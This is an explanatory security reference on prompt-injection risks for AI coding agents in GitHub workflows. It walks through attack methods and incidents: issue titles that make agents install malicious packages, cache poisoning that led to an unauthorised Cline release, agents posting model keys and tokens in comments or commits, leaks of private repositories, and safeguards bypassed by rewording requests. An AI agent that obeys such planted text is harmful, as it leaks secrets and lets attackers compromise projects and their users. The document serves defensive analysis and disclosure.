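A workflow can also obtain a credential that is created only on request. With OpenID Connect (OIDC), a runner requests a signed statement from GitHub identifying its repository and workflow, and an outside service exchanges that statement for a token. Projects use OIDC to avoid storing long-lived secrets, so an owner who checks only the list of stored secrets will not see these credentials. Anthropic's component uses OIDC by default to log in to its GitHub App, so its sample workflows all include the necessary permission. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk*, a report on vulnerabilities in that component, lists these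 credentials among the most valuable targets on the runner because an attacker could use them to obtain more powerful tokens.

### Four questions for grading an action

The following questions are this reference's own working method for comparing actions, and not a published standard.

An outsider can cause an action if the agent reads text the outsider can write and either holds the tool for that action or produces output that a later script uses to carry it out. This is true even if the model has a record of refusing planted instructions.

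An action is riskier when it uses authority that the outsider lacks. Anyone can comment on a public issue, so an agent that posts an outsider's words gives them little beyond the use of the bot's name. An agent that pushes to the main branch for an outsider lets them make a change they could not make themselves. The action is not safe just because the agent's credential permits it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may allow access to a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised.

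An action is riskier if it can do harm before anyone undoes it. An owner can reverse almost any action on GitHub, for example by deleting a comment, removing a label or reverting a commit. But deleting a comment that contains a password does not help if someone has already copied the password, and withdrawing a malicious package does not remove it from the computers of people who installed it.

An action is riskier when nothing checks it before it takes effect. The check can be a reviewer who must approve a merge, or a program that accepts only labels from a fixed list. It has to be separate from the agent, because planted text that misleads the agent can also distort its review of its own work. One way to add such a check is a staged write, in which the agent only proposes a change and a separate job checks it and carries it out.

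The table answers these questions for a public repository where the agent reads outsiders' text and has the tool being rated, so the answer to the first question is always yes. It rates each action as if the agent had no credentials or other tools. The exception is running commands, which can't be rated separately from whatever else is on the runner.

| Action | Uses authority the outsider lacks? | Can someone undo it in time? | Does a check come first? | Grade and reason |
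|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the agent | Yes, the owner's model account | No, the run costs money at once | Only if the workflow checks who starts it | **Low:** each run costs little |
| Reading the project's public files | No | Nothing to undo | No | **Low:** anyone can already read them |
| Adding a label | Yes | Usually | Rarely | **Low:** a wrong label is easy to remove, unless other automation acts on it first |
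| Posting a comment | Only the bot's name | Not always, as people may read it immediately | Rarely | **Low:** outsiders can comment anyway, though readers may trust the bot more |
| Fetching a web page | Sometimes, if the runner can reach private services | No | Only if network rules limit the addresses | **Medium:** the page can bring in new instructions, and the request can carry data out |
| Searching private repositories | Yes | Not once the contents have left | Rarely | **Medium:** the agent learns things that it must not be able to pass on |
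| Editing files on the runner | Yes | Yes, if the job ends there | Sometimes | **Medium:** later steps in the same job may run the edited files |
| Opening a pull request | Slightly, as the project's bot is the author | Yes, until someone merges it | Usually a reviewer | **Medium:** the reviewer may miss a harmful change |
| Approving a pull request | Yes | Until someone merges it | No, the approval is supposed to be the check | **Medium:** high if the approval is enough to allow a merge |
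| Pushing commits | Yes | Often on a side branch, less often on the main one | Only if branch rules demand a review | **High:** code may run or reach users before anyone reads it |
| Running commands | Yes, whatever the runner can reach | No | Rarely | **High:** commands can use any credential within reach and perform many of the other actions |
| Editing workflow files | Yes | Not if the new workflow runs first | Only if branch rules demand a review | **High:** the attacker can decide what later runs do with the project's secrets |
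| Merging a pull request | Yes | Not if users or release automation act first | Not unless something blocks the merge | **High:** an outsider's code becomes the project's code |
| Publishing a release | Yes | No, users may install it immediately | Only if the release waits for approval | **High:** the harm reaches everyone who installs it |

The grades are judgements, not totals of the answers. Starting the agent does badly on most of the questions but is still graded the lowest risk, because the loss per run is so small. Editing files on the runner would be graded low risk if the agent always ran as the last step of its job. OpenAI recommends this for Codex so that later steps do not inherit unexpected changes.

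The order within the high grade is also debatable. A malicious release can hurt far more people than a single command on a runner, but agents are more likely to be able to run commands. All five workflows in GitInject's inventory could run at least some commands, and none listed a separate tool for merging or publishing. An attacker can also reach a release indirectly. In the Clinejection case, an issue's text set off a chain of events that ended in the release of an unauthorised package.

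### Running up the owner's bill

The bottom row of the table describes the only attack that worked on all four vendors' agents in GitInject. The attacker opens a pull request with a description of 65,536 characters, the most GitHub allows, and asks for a very long answer. The repository owner pays the model's provider for both the input and the output.

Isbarov and colleagues measured two such runs with Anthropic's component and calculated the cost for Claude Opus 4.7. Providers charge by the token, which here means a fragment of a word, not a credential. The description was about 22,100 tokens long, and the answer reached the researchers' limit of 32,000. At $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, reading the description once costs about 11 cents and writing the answer costs 80 cents, for a total of 91 cents. The actual bill was $1.11 because the component resends the whole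 conversation to the model at every step, so the owner pays for the description each time.

Runs the model refused still cost $0.32 each, because the provider charges for input even when the response is short. A model that refuses therefore reduces the cost of an attack by about 70 percent but can't eliminate it. Removing the agent's tools doesn't prevent the charge either, because the workflow still calls the model.

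The researchers project that 100 pull requests would cost $32 to $111 in model charges and take 400 minutes of runner time. They did not run a campaign of that size, and GitHub might have slowed or blocked one. A company would barely notice the bill, but a volunteer who pays for the key personally might. Anthropic's documentation suggests limiting the number of steps, the job length and the number of parallel runs, which caps the loss from any one attempt.

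Isbarov and colleagues also describe a related attack they chose not to test. An outsider could repeatedly submit material that breaks the provider's content rules, and the provider might then suspend the owner's key. Reviews would stop, and maintainers might mistake the failed runs for an ordinary fault. The researchers rate this attack low severity because the submissions would be conspicuous and nobody outside the providers knows how many it would take.

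### One comment tool, with and without a secret

The same tool can deserve different grades in different situations. Suppose a project's agent reads the text of each new issue and posts a summary as a comment, but has no access to files. An outsider who gains control of the agent can make it post an insult, a false statement or a link to a malicious site. This is a nuisance and could fool some readers, but the outsider could have posted the same words from their own account, and a maintainer can delete them.

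To make the summaries more useful, the maintainers then add a checkout step and a file-reading tool so the agent can look at the relevant code. Anyone can already read the code on a public project, but the checkout step has also saved the workflow token among the project's files. An outsider can now plant an instruction telling the agent to read that file and include the token in the summary.

Reading the token does no harm while it stays on the runner, but an agent that can also post comments can publish it. An attacker then has to use the token before it expires, and what they can do with it depends on the permissions the workflow gave it. If the agent publishes the model key instead, the attacker can keep using it until the owner notices and replaces it.

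In GitInject's test of the Codex review workflow, GPT-4o mini published the token when the pull request text contained an instruction to do so, and GPT-5 published it when the instruction was in AGENTS.md. An agent does not need a comment tool to publish a token. OpenAI's sample has a separate job that posts the agent's final message, whatever it contains, and an attacker can use that job just as well as a comment tool.

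### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) named the dangerous combination in this example: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. When an agent has all three, an attacker can use the content to make it fetch the data and send it out. Willison attributes the problem to models' inability to tell reliably whose instructions to follow.

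A single tool can provide all three capabilities. Willison's example is a GitHub connector built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking tools to models. It could read public issues that an attacker had written, read the owner's private repositories, and open pull requests that would expose their contents.

When researchers found such flaws in finished products, vendors usually fixed them by closing the channel through which data left. Willison points out that nobody can do this for people who assemble their own tools, and maintainers who write an agent workflow are in much the same position. Closing the channels is harder because there are so many. Data can leave through any tool that can make a web request, even if it only loads an image, or through a link that a person might click.

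### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned this diagnosis into a rule for designers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs (A)
- it can access sensitive systems or private data (B)
- it can change state or communicate externally (C)

An agent that needs all three should not run unsupervised. Meta asks for human approval or "another reliable means of validation". It credits Willison's trifecta and a similarly named policy for Chromium, the project behind the Chrome browser.

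The most important difference from Willison's trifecta, which covers only data theft, is the phrase "change state". An agent that deletes a branch or merges malicious code has property C even though it steals nothing. Meta also widens private data to include sensitive systems, and allows an agent to change its combination of properties partway through a session. For example, an agent might browse the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

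Isbarov and colleagues call the trifecta the precondition for prompt injection attacks in general, a broader claim than Willison's. But their own results include attacks that need no private data, such as a planted file that makes a reviewer overlook a security flaw.

Microsoft recommends the Rule of Two for AI workflows on GitHub. The five workflows in GitInject's inventory each read text or files from a contribution, could reach at least one credential, and could publish their output. All five therefore had the rule's three properties while running without supervision.

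A project could restrict any one of three things: the agent's input, its credentials, or its output. It could run the agent only on material from people with write access, though outsiders would then get no automatic help. It could keep every credential, including the model key, out of the agent's reach, so that there is nothing worth stealing. Or it could let the agent read anything but hold back its output until something has checked it.

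### Objections to the Rule of Two

Willison welcomed the rule but soon objected to Meta's original diagram, which marked every combination of two properties as "safe". He argued in *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) that untrusted input combined with the ability to change state can do harm even if the agent has no access to private systems or data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, and that an agent without it can change things freely only where they do not matter, such as in a tight sandbox. Meta nevertheless replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

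Ayzenberg's reply closes the gap, but it also makes two of the properties hard to tell apart. A project's main branch is a sensitive system, so an agent that can push to it has property B, and it has property C because it can change the branch. This is true even if there are no secrets on the runner. For the actions graded high in the table, the three-part rule therefore reduces to a simpler one. An agent that reads outsiders' text should not be able to take these actions unless something checks them first.

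The rule also deliberately leaves out some harms. Meta aims it at the most serious consequences of prompt injection and lists misinformation in an agent's answer among the lesser ones. That may be right for a travel assistant, but in a code review, a false all-clear can help malicious code get into a product. Most attacks of this kind worked in GitInject. The agent only had to leave something out of its comment, without using a tool or revealing a secret.

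Another weakness is that the rule counts properties within one session, while text on GitHub remains after the session ends. An agent with no access to secrets might summarise a stranger's issue in a comment. A more powerful agent, set up to read only what the project's own accounts have written, could later read that comment as trusted input. Each agent has only two of the properties when judged separately, but the stranger's words have reached an agent that holds secrets and can act. To apply the rule properly, a project has to treat anything an agent wrote after reading outsiders' text as untrusted.

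The evidence that filters make it safe to keep all three properties is poor. According to Willison's summary, *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). Most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. When attackers could adapt to each defence, the success rate rose above 90 percent for most of them, and human attackers in a competition with a $20,000 prize fund beat them all. Willison took this as a strong argument for restricting which of the properties an agent combines, rather than relying on filters.

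Meta admits that its exception for supervised agents can fail because people may confirm a warning without reading it. It also says the rule is a poor fit for background agents when stopping for a person would be disruptive or ineffective. Agents triggered by repository events run in the background, and projects adopt them largely so that nobody has to be present.

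## Why is running scripts usually the most dangerous action?

A labelling tool can only add or remove labels, so an outsider who takes control of it can cause little harm beyond wrong labels. A shell has no such built-in limit, because every command starts a program that can do whatever the credentials and network connections around it allow.

A shell is as dangerous as the worst action its commands can perform. If another tool's credential is on the same runner, a command can read that credential and do what the tool does. The other tool can be more dangerous than the shell only if its credential is somewhere the agent's commands can't reach, such as in a separate job.

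Maintainers can restrict the agent to a list of approved commands, but the list only controls which programs start. Package installers, test runners and build tools run code that someone else wrote. An agent limited to the project's test command can still run anything an outsider has put in the tests.

### Running a contributor's code without deceiving the agent

Suppose a maintainer asks an agent whether a stranger's pull request passes the tests. The agent fetches the branch, installs the packages it needs and starts the tests, as the maintainer intended. This executes the stranger's code on the runner. The agent followed no planted instruction, so even a model that always resists prompt injection would have done the same.

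Installing a package can be enough to run an outsider's code. With npm, the usual package manager for JavaScript, a package can include scripts that run automatically before or after installation. The agent sees the command it gave but has no chance to inspect those scripts before they run. An outsider can add such a package through a pull request.

Tests are programs too, and some test files run even if the test command doesn't name them. *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisoned 7,600 GitHub Repos* (Faisal, 2026) describes malware that attackers placed either in a small package of utilities or in conftest.py, a file that Python test suites load automatically. If the malware is in conftest.py, an agent starts it by running the tests. The security company Apiiro estimates that the campaign reached at least 7,609 repositories.

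Build and maintenance scripts carry the same risk. In February 2026, an attacker exploited one in the open-source project Akri, according to StepSecurity, a company that makes security tools for GitHub Actions. Akri had a workflow that raised the project's version number when someone posted a certain comment on a pull request. The attacker altered the script that changes the version in a fork, opened a pull request, and posted the comment. The workflow fetched the fork's code and ran the altered script without checking who had commented. It failed only afterwards, when it could not authenticate to push the result.

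The attack was part of a campaign known as hackerbot-claw. An advisory published by Openwall (2026) on 1 March described it as an autonomous campaign that scanned public repositories for insecure workflows, including ones that ran code from forks or put unchecked text into shell scripts. According to Datadog Security Labs (2026), the campaign used AI and ran its own code in more than half of the repositories it targeted. Akri's workflow had no AI system, and a fixed script was enough for the attack to succeed.

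The weaknesses the campaign looked for are common. Datadog also found that 38 percent of organisations had at least one workflow vulnerable to script injection or dangerous triggers.

Outsiders can supply code that the workflow will run. If the agent has a shell, they can also write text that gets it to fetch and run code from elsewhere.

### A routine setup error

An agent might read a project's files before running anything, but this check can fail even when the agent is cautious. In June 2026, 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in AI systems, published *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*. For this demonstration, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) built a repository that looked like an ordinary deployment tool and asked Claude Code to get it running.

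The project's notes described a normal first-time setup. The agent installed the required packages and tried to use the tool, which failed with an error message naming a setup command to run first. The agent ran that command, as a developer probably would have. It started a script that looked up a setting in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses, and ran the returned text as code. The attacker controlled that text, and running it opened a connection that gave them a shell on the developer's computer. The developer's terminal showed only two ordinary lines about setup.

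The harmful command was never in the repository, so neither a reviewer nor a scanner could have found it there. Hall and Engelbrecht also describe the repository as containing no malicious code, which is debatable because one line of the script ran whatever the lookup returned. A careful reviewer could reject that line without knowing what the lookup would return, but Claude Code did not stop at it. The demonstration shows that the attack can work, but not how often.

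It happened on a developer's own machine, where an attacker can also install something that survives a restart. A runner that GitHub discards after each job is less useful for that, but an attacker can copy its credentials in seconds. If the project's agent builds or tests outsiders' pull requests, an outsider could use one to get the same kind of setup script onto a runner.

Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show what a setup command will run, including anything its scripts download. That would help a developer at the keyboard, but there may be nobody to read it when the agent works on a runner.

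### Cline's triage agent

The best-documented case of an agent's shell endangering a project's releases involves Cline, an open-source coding assistant with a reported five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow to sort new issues. The workflow ran Anthropic's component with Claude Opus 4.5 rather than Cline's own agent, and anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue.

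In *Clinejection* (2026), security researcher Adnan Khan described a weakness in an agent that could run shell commands, read, write and edit files, search the project, and search the web and fetch pages. GitHub pasted each issue's title directly into the agent's prompt, so a stranger could give the agent instructions by writing them there.

The maintainers had limited some of the damage. The workflow's token could read the repository and change issues, but could not push code. They had supplied it in place of the Claude GitHub App's broader token, which GMO Flatt Security considers a risk when a workflow reads untrusted input. The only secret given directly to the job was the key for Anthropic's models.

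Khan tested the first step of an attack on a copy of the repository, using his own model key. He wrote an issue title that presented installing a package as a routine step before the agent's work. The agent installed the package, and the package's installation script ran his code. This worked every time, though he does not say how many times he tried it.

Opus 4.5 was also the most resistant model in Gray Swan's competition. Even when the average success rate is low, an attacker who finds a request that fits the agent's job may be able to use it successfully many times.

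### How a shared cache connects two jobs

The triage job shared a cache with the workflow that published Cline's nightly releases, which were test versions built automatically each night. A maintainer who looked only at the job's permissions might have missed this risk and concluded that an attacker could at worst spend money on the model key and tamper with issues.

A cache saves a project from downloading the same packages for every run. One job stores a copy of the packages under a name, called a key, and later jobs use the key to find the copy and unpack it. The key in Cline's nightly workflow included a fingerprint of the file that lists the project's packages. This prevented a job from using packages meant for an older list, but because the fingerprint covered only the list, jobs could not use it to detect whether someone had altered the packages themselves.

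In cache poisoning, an attacker who can run code in one job stores altered files under a key that another job will use. The second job unpacks the files and runs them with its own credentials. The attacker doesn't need permission to change the second job or read its secrets. On GitHub, workflows that run on the default branch share a cache, and they can write to it even if their workflow files don't mention caching.

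GitHub does not let a job overwrite an existing cache entry, and the triage job's token could not delete one. But GitHub also limits each repository's cache, normally to 10 GB, and removes the least recently used entries when the cache exceeds that limit. An attacker can fill the cache until GitHub removes a legitimate entry, then save their own under the same key.

GitHub had made this substitution harder by stopping jobs from writing to the cache after they finished, which gave attackers less time. But on 20 November 2025, it began removing excess cache entries immediately instead of about once a day, so an attacker could complete the substitution during a single run. Cline added its triage agent a month later.

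Cline's nightly release job started at about 2 a.m. UTC, took packages from the shared cache and held tokens for publishing to npm and to two marketplaces for editor extensions. The workflow for full releases did not use the cache, but anyone who stole the nightly tokens could still publish a full release. Both marketplaces tie a token to the publisher, not to a particular extension, and Cline used the same npm package for nightly and full releases.

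### From the first report to the unauthorised release

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company, but got no substantive answer. He made the flaw public on 9 February. The company removed the vulnerable workflows and began replacing its credentials within 30 minutes, according to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026).

The next day, someone wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to have working Cline tokens for npm and OpenVSX, one of the two extension marketplaces. Khan passed the message on, and Cline replied on 11 February that it had revoked every publishing token. But someone at the company had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Cline had checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens.

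At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, an unknown person used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The release contained the same program as the previous version, plus a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the user's computer. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m., then deprecated the unauthorised one and revoked the correct token. The unauthorised release had been live for about eight hours.

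Cline found no unauthorised versions of its editor extensions or changes to its source code. It rated the harm to users as low, which seems fair, but that was largely the attacker's choice, since the same token could have published a version that stole passwords. Cline had told Khan that its production release process required a maintainer's approval, but the attacker bypassed it by publishing straight to npm.

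### Which parts of the attack are certain

The evidence is stronger for some parts of this sequence than for others, although news reports often present it as one continuous attack, from an issue title to the release on npm.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An issue title makes the triage agent run an outsider's code | Khan did this on a copy of the repository, and Cline confirms the settings that made it possible |
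| Code in the triage job can alter packages that the nightly release job uses | Cline confirms that the jobs shared a cache; Khan did not try this step on Cline |
| Someone altered Cline's cache | Khan inferred this from unusual failures in nightly runs |
| Someone stole the npm token by this route | Inferred; Cline explains how an attacker could have done it, but does not identify the issue or run involved |
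| Someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 | Cline confirms this |

The unusual failures occurred in several nightly runs between 31 January and 3 February, before the flaw was public. The checkout component's final clean-up step failed without printing anything, which Khan recognised as a sign of a cache-poisoning tool he had published as a proof of concept. He thought the triage agent was the most obvious way in, but said he could not be sure. He also presumed, but did not establish, that the person behind the February release had exploited the same flaw.

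Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that link as fact. It is the most likely explanation, since the nightly job held the token, its runs had shown signs of tampering, and someone claimed to have the tokens a week before the release. But tokens can leak in other ways, and neither Khan nor Cline has published a record connecting a particular issue to the theft.

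A project deciding whether to give its own agent a shell doesn't need to know whether this attacker used Cline's confirmed settings, which were dangerous either way. Khan had advised taking away the agent's shell and its tools for writing and editing files. Cline removed the triage agent and said that any future automation of this kind would be read-only, without a shell. In its view, giving a model a shell while it reads untrusted input is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

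The company also stopped using caches in workflows that hold publishing credentials and replaced its long-lived npm token with short-lived OIDC credentials. Both measures would help against an attacker who got into the triage job without deceiving an agent.

### A job with nothing to steal

In *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular*, Khan describes how he had already carried out the step he left untested on Cline, in a project where no AI agent was involved. In December 2025, the team behind Angular, Google's web application framework, added a small test workflow to one of its supporting repositories. The workflow pasted the name of a pull request's branch into a shell script, so anyone could run commands by putting them in the branch name.

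The job had a read-only token and no secrets, and it only printed some information about the repository, but Khan still used it to poison the cache. The next day, a scheduled job that updates the project's dependencies unpacked the altered files and sent him the access token of Angular's bot account.

That token could change labels in the main Angular repository but could not write to its branches. Khan worked out the remaining steps of the attack but did not attempt them, because that would have meant putting harmful code into a real product. The project normally cancelled approvals when someone changed a pull request, but it made an exception for the bot. An attacker with the bot's token could therefore have altered one of the bot's pull requests after maintainers had approved it. If the maintainers then merged it, the attacker could have obtained a key with administrative control of the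 repository.

Google fixed the flaw, classed it as a possible supply chain compromise and paid Khan $31,337. That classification relied partly on steps that nobody had carried out, and they would have worked only if a maintainer merged the altered change without noticing. Khan stole the bot's token without needing a maintainer to miss anything, and he started from a job that had no secrets. A maintainer therefore can't judge how dangerous shell access is just by listing the secrets and permissions of the job where the shell runs.

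### When a shell is the safer tool

The best counterexample to ranking shells as more dangerous than other tools is a shell in a container (a closed-off environment on the runner) that has no secrets, network access or shared cache. An outsider who takes control of this shell can waste some computing time until the job ends and the container disappears. They gain almost nothing, because they could have run the same commands on their own computer.

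An agent that has no shell but can read a model key and post comments is more dangerous, because it can publish the key in one step. Running commands has a high risk grade in the table because of what is usually on a runner, so a project that has removed those things can give its shell a lower grade.

Removing them is difficult. The program that runs the agent needs the model key, so that program must run outside the container and send in only the commands. The network restrictions must cover more than web traffic, because in the 0DIN demonstration the harmful command arrived as the answer to a DNS lookup. Later jobs must not run or unpack any files that the container produced, even if they look like ordinary packages or test results.

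These limits also make the agent's work harder. Without a network connection, an agent can't download the packages that a contributor's change requires, so someone has to put them in the container beforehand. Builds also take longer without a cache. A project that wants its agent to build and test strangers' code may be tempted to relax the limits one at a time, and each exception can again give an attacker a route to something valuable.

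Even a perfectly closed container protects only against what commands do inside it. The agent still reads their output, and an outsider can write tests that print instructions. If the agent follows those instructions, it acts outside the container, with whatever other tools and credentials it has there.

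## How can posting a comment give away secrets or private code?

Posting a comment is riskier than it looks because the comment can show anyone who opens the page whatever the agent has read during the run, as with the issue summary that included a workflow token.

An attacker normally needs somewhere to send stolen data, such as a server they control, and a project can block connections to unknown servers. That block doesn't stop an agent from posting the data in a comment, because the comment goes to GitHub, which the agent has to reach to do its job. The attacker then only has to reload the page to read it. Deleting the comment may be too late, since GitHub also emails new comments to people who follow the issue.

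Removing only an agent's comment tool may leave it several other ways to publish data. An agent that can edit an issue can write a password into the issue's text, and restoring the original text leaves the password in the edit history. Each run also produces a log, which anyone with a GitHub account can open on a public repository. An agent that commits a file to a pull request publishes that file too, and closing the pull request does not remove the commit.

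### An edited issue in Google's own repository

In December 2025, the security company Aikido disclosed a leak through an edited issue. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* traces the leak through the public repository of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, where a workflow used the agent to sort new issues. The workflow used variables to put each issue's title and body into the prompt, which stops only script injection.

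The agent had access to a key for Google's models, a Google Cloud access token, and a workflow token that could change code, issues and pull requests. But it could run only four commands, which printed text or let it view, edit and comment on issues. In Aikido's test, an issue with planted instructions led the agent to replace the issue's text with the model key and the workflow token. Daelman says the cloud token could have leaked the same way.

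Aikido ran the test on a private fork with test credentials, so no real Google secret became public. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report. Aikido, which sells a scanner for such flaws, also says that at least five Fortune 500 companies had workflows with the same pattern. It withheld details of the other cases while their owners worked on fixes, and it had confirmed a working attack on only some of the workflows it found.

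### One method against three vendors' agents

In April 2026, security researcher Aonan Guan published attacks on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Guan developed two of the attacks with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. Guan named the method Comment and Control, after the "command and control" servers attackers usually use to direct hacked computers. In these attacks, GitHub itself carried both the instructions and the stolen data. The table is based on Guan's own account, reposted as ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), and on SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

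| Agent | What started it | What it published, and where | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | A pull request with instructions in its title | The model key and workflow token, in a comment and in the run's log | Anthropic blocked one command, expanded its security documentation and paid $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | An issue with instructions in its title and comments | The model key, in a comment on the issue | Google added protective instructions to the agent's prompt and paid $1,337 |
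| GitHub Copilot agent | A maintainer assigning it an issue that contained hidden instructions | Four credentials, in a file committed to a pull request | GitHub called the exposure a known limitation of its design and paid $500 |

Anthropic's review component started Claude without restricting its tools and let it inherit every credential in the job's environment. An outsider working from a fork could get secrets this way only if the project made them available to runs triggered from forks. The attack on Google's agent began with an issue, so this condition did not apply.

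Copilot had the most protection of the three. GitHub removed credentials from the agent's shell environment, scanned its commits for secrets and restricted its network connections. Guan got past all three measures. The network restriction could not block commits, because Copilot must be able to push code to GitHub. The maintainer who assigned the issue saw only a harmless request, because GitHub's web page did not display the rest of the issue.

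Guan considered the fixes narrow. Google's fix left the agent with the same tools, and Anthropic's blocked one command although others could retrieve the same information. Guan had not attempted a full attack on Anthropic's revised version, but told SecurityWeek that the agent still had far more tools than a security reviewer needs.

Guan, Liu and Zhong then worked with others on a program that searches for such weaknesses automatically. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the program works out what starts a workflow, where the outsider's text appears in the prompt and which tools the agent can use. The program then writes an attack and revises it until the attack works within those limits. The paper reports 4,174 GitHub workflows that an attacker could take over, more than eight times the 496 exploitable weaknesses that Wang and colleagues confirmed. The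 two teams used different methods, and neither number is an estimate of the share of all projects at risk.

Fendley and colleagues describe a case involving Google's component in which the agent disclosed credentials despite three safeguards. The prompt labelled the outsider's text as untrusted, the agent's software added safety rules, and the agent could run only approved commands. However, those commands could still access the credentials, and the agent could report what it found. Google has fixed this flaw too.

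### A gap in Claude Code's isolation

In Microsoft's lab test, the agent read the model key with Claude Code's file-reading tool because that tool lacked the isolation that protected the shell. Depending on the workflow, the agent could then post the key in a comment on the issue, or send it to an outside server by fetching a web page or running a networked command. Some workflows also printed the agent's full output in a public log, which could expose the key.

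An AI model tested the component from the outside for an hour and found nothing useful. Microsoft's researchers found the flaw only after they gave a model the component's code and directed its analysis.

Anthropic's May 2026 fix blocks access to the system files that held the key, but it doesn't change the ways the agent can send information out. If a project keeps another password in an ordinary file that the agent can open, the agent can still post it in a comment.

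### Private code instead of a password

An agent can leak something valuable even if it never finds a credential. In July 2026, Noma Security's research group, Noma Labs, disclosed an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows, which lets teams describe automation in ordinary prose for an agent to carry out. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow in a public repository that read an issue's title and body and replied with a comment. The agent could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

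The researchers opened an issue that looked like a routine request from a colleague. Assigning the issue triggered the workflow, and in this case another automation assigned it. The agent then fetched the README files from a public repository and a private one, and posted both in a public comment. Levi says the attack also worked with other triggers.

Noma used its own repositories, and the private file had no value. But the same attack would have worked on unreleased source code or a customer's name in a private issue. Restricting what the agent could change in a repository would not have prevented the leak, which required only permission to read private files and post comments.

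### Bad product or bad configuration?

Some of these attacks work only if a project turns off a default protection. By default, for example, people without write access can't start Anthropic's or OpenAI's main components. Daelman calls the setting that opens Anthropic's component to everyone "extremely dangerous", and says an attacker who can start such a workflow can almost always obtain a privileged workflow token. For an attack through OpenAI's component to work, a project would have to open access to everyone and also weaken a separate safety setting.

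Some of the blame belongs to vendors. Google's own staff had combined untrusted text, powerful credentials and a way to post publicly in the Gemini CLI repository's workflow. The Claude Code flaw was more clearly a fault in the product. The project in Microsoft's test had opened the agent to strangers, but Anthropic had built a protection for that case, and it didn't cover one tool.

Anthropic told Guan that its security review component "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". That warning helps people decide where to deploy it, but a tool that reviews outsiders' pull requests has to read text that outsiders wrote. GitHub first closed the Copilot report, saying it knew about the issue and could not reproduce it. It reopened the report after Guan showed that Copilot's software contained a filter meant to prevent the exposure.

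The dispute over GitLost is mostly about how much access the workflow had. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the leak to both excessive permissions and a safeguard that the researchers could get around with the right wording. It notes that GitHub's guidance already advised giving agents as little access as possible. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, by contrast, reports that the flaw has no code fix.

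The permissions were the more important fault in this test. A workflow token normally covers only its own repository, so someone had to give the agent wider access. Without that access, the agent could not have leaked the private file even if it had obeyed every instruction. GitHub's safeguard also failed, so owners should not treat it as a reason to grant such access.

Whether a vendor treats a problem as a software flaw or a configuration issue affects who hears about it. Vendors often give a software flaw a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue that security tools use to warn affected users. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that none of the three vendors in Comment and Control published an advisory or assigned a CVE number. The news site Forkast says the same of GitHub's response to GitLost, though GitHub updated its documentation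 to describe the vulnerable setup. A maintainer who relies on automatic security alerts could have missed all these cases.

### Why scanning and refusal leave gaps

GitHub scans several places for secrets and hides known ones in logs. This catches many accidents, such as a developer committing a key. But in both Microsoft's test and Guan's attack on Copilot, GitHub's scanner failed to recognise real credentials. A project can't assume that a comment is safe just because the scanner didn't flag it.

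Scanning also does little to protect private information that is not a credential. Keys from a given provider usually share a recognisable format, but a paragraph from an internal design document has no such format. In GitLost, a scanner would have had to detect that the text came from a private repository, even though a neighbouring public repository contained almost identical text.

A model may refuse to publish a secret, but only if it recognises it. Microsoft found that Claude read credentials more readily than it printed them. The model may therefore have already read a key when it decides whether to publish it. Only its judgement then keeps the key out of the comment, and that judgement failed in the lab test.

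Refusing is even harder when the request resembles the agent's normal work. An agent that answers questions about a project is supposed to quote the documentation, and a private file may contain nothing that marks it as private. GitHub's safeguards initially blocked Noma's request, but the researchers tried variations until one worked, and an attacker with a free account can do the same.

### What people have tried on real projects

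All four disclosures came from researchers' own tests, not actual thefts. To find real attempts, Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for instructions in text that GitHub does not display. They found 43 attacks spanning just over a year, or about one in every 3.3 million items.

The attacks were rare, but more than half targeted a maintainer's own agent for sorting issues, reviewing code or running automated jobs. One in five named that agent's tools or output fields, which suggests the attacker had read the workflow file.

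One of the 43 appeared in July 2026 in the Gemini CLI repository, where Aikido had found its flaw the year before. The visible part of the issue was an ordinary bug report. The hidden part contained instructions for the agent that looks for duplicate issues to copy the workflow token into a value that a later step might print or post, so the agent itself would not have needed to write a comment.

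Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models, and one small, fast model carried out 19 percent of them. None worked once the researchers removed the hidden comments from the text. Their count of 43 is a minimum because they looked only for hidden text, which leaves out attacks in plain view, such as the issue in GitLost. The replay also does not show how often attackers succeeded on real projects.

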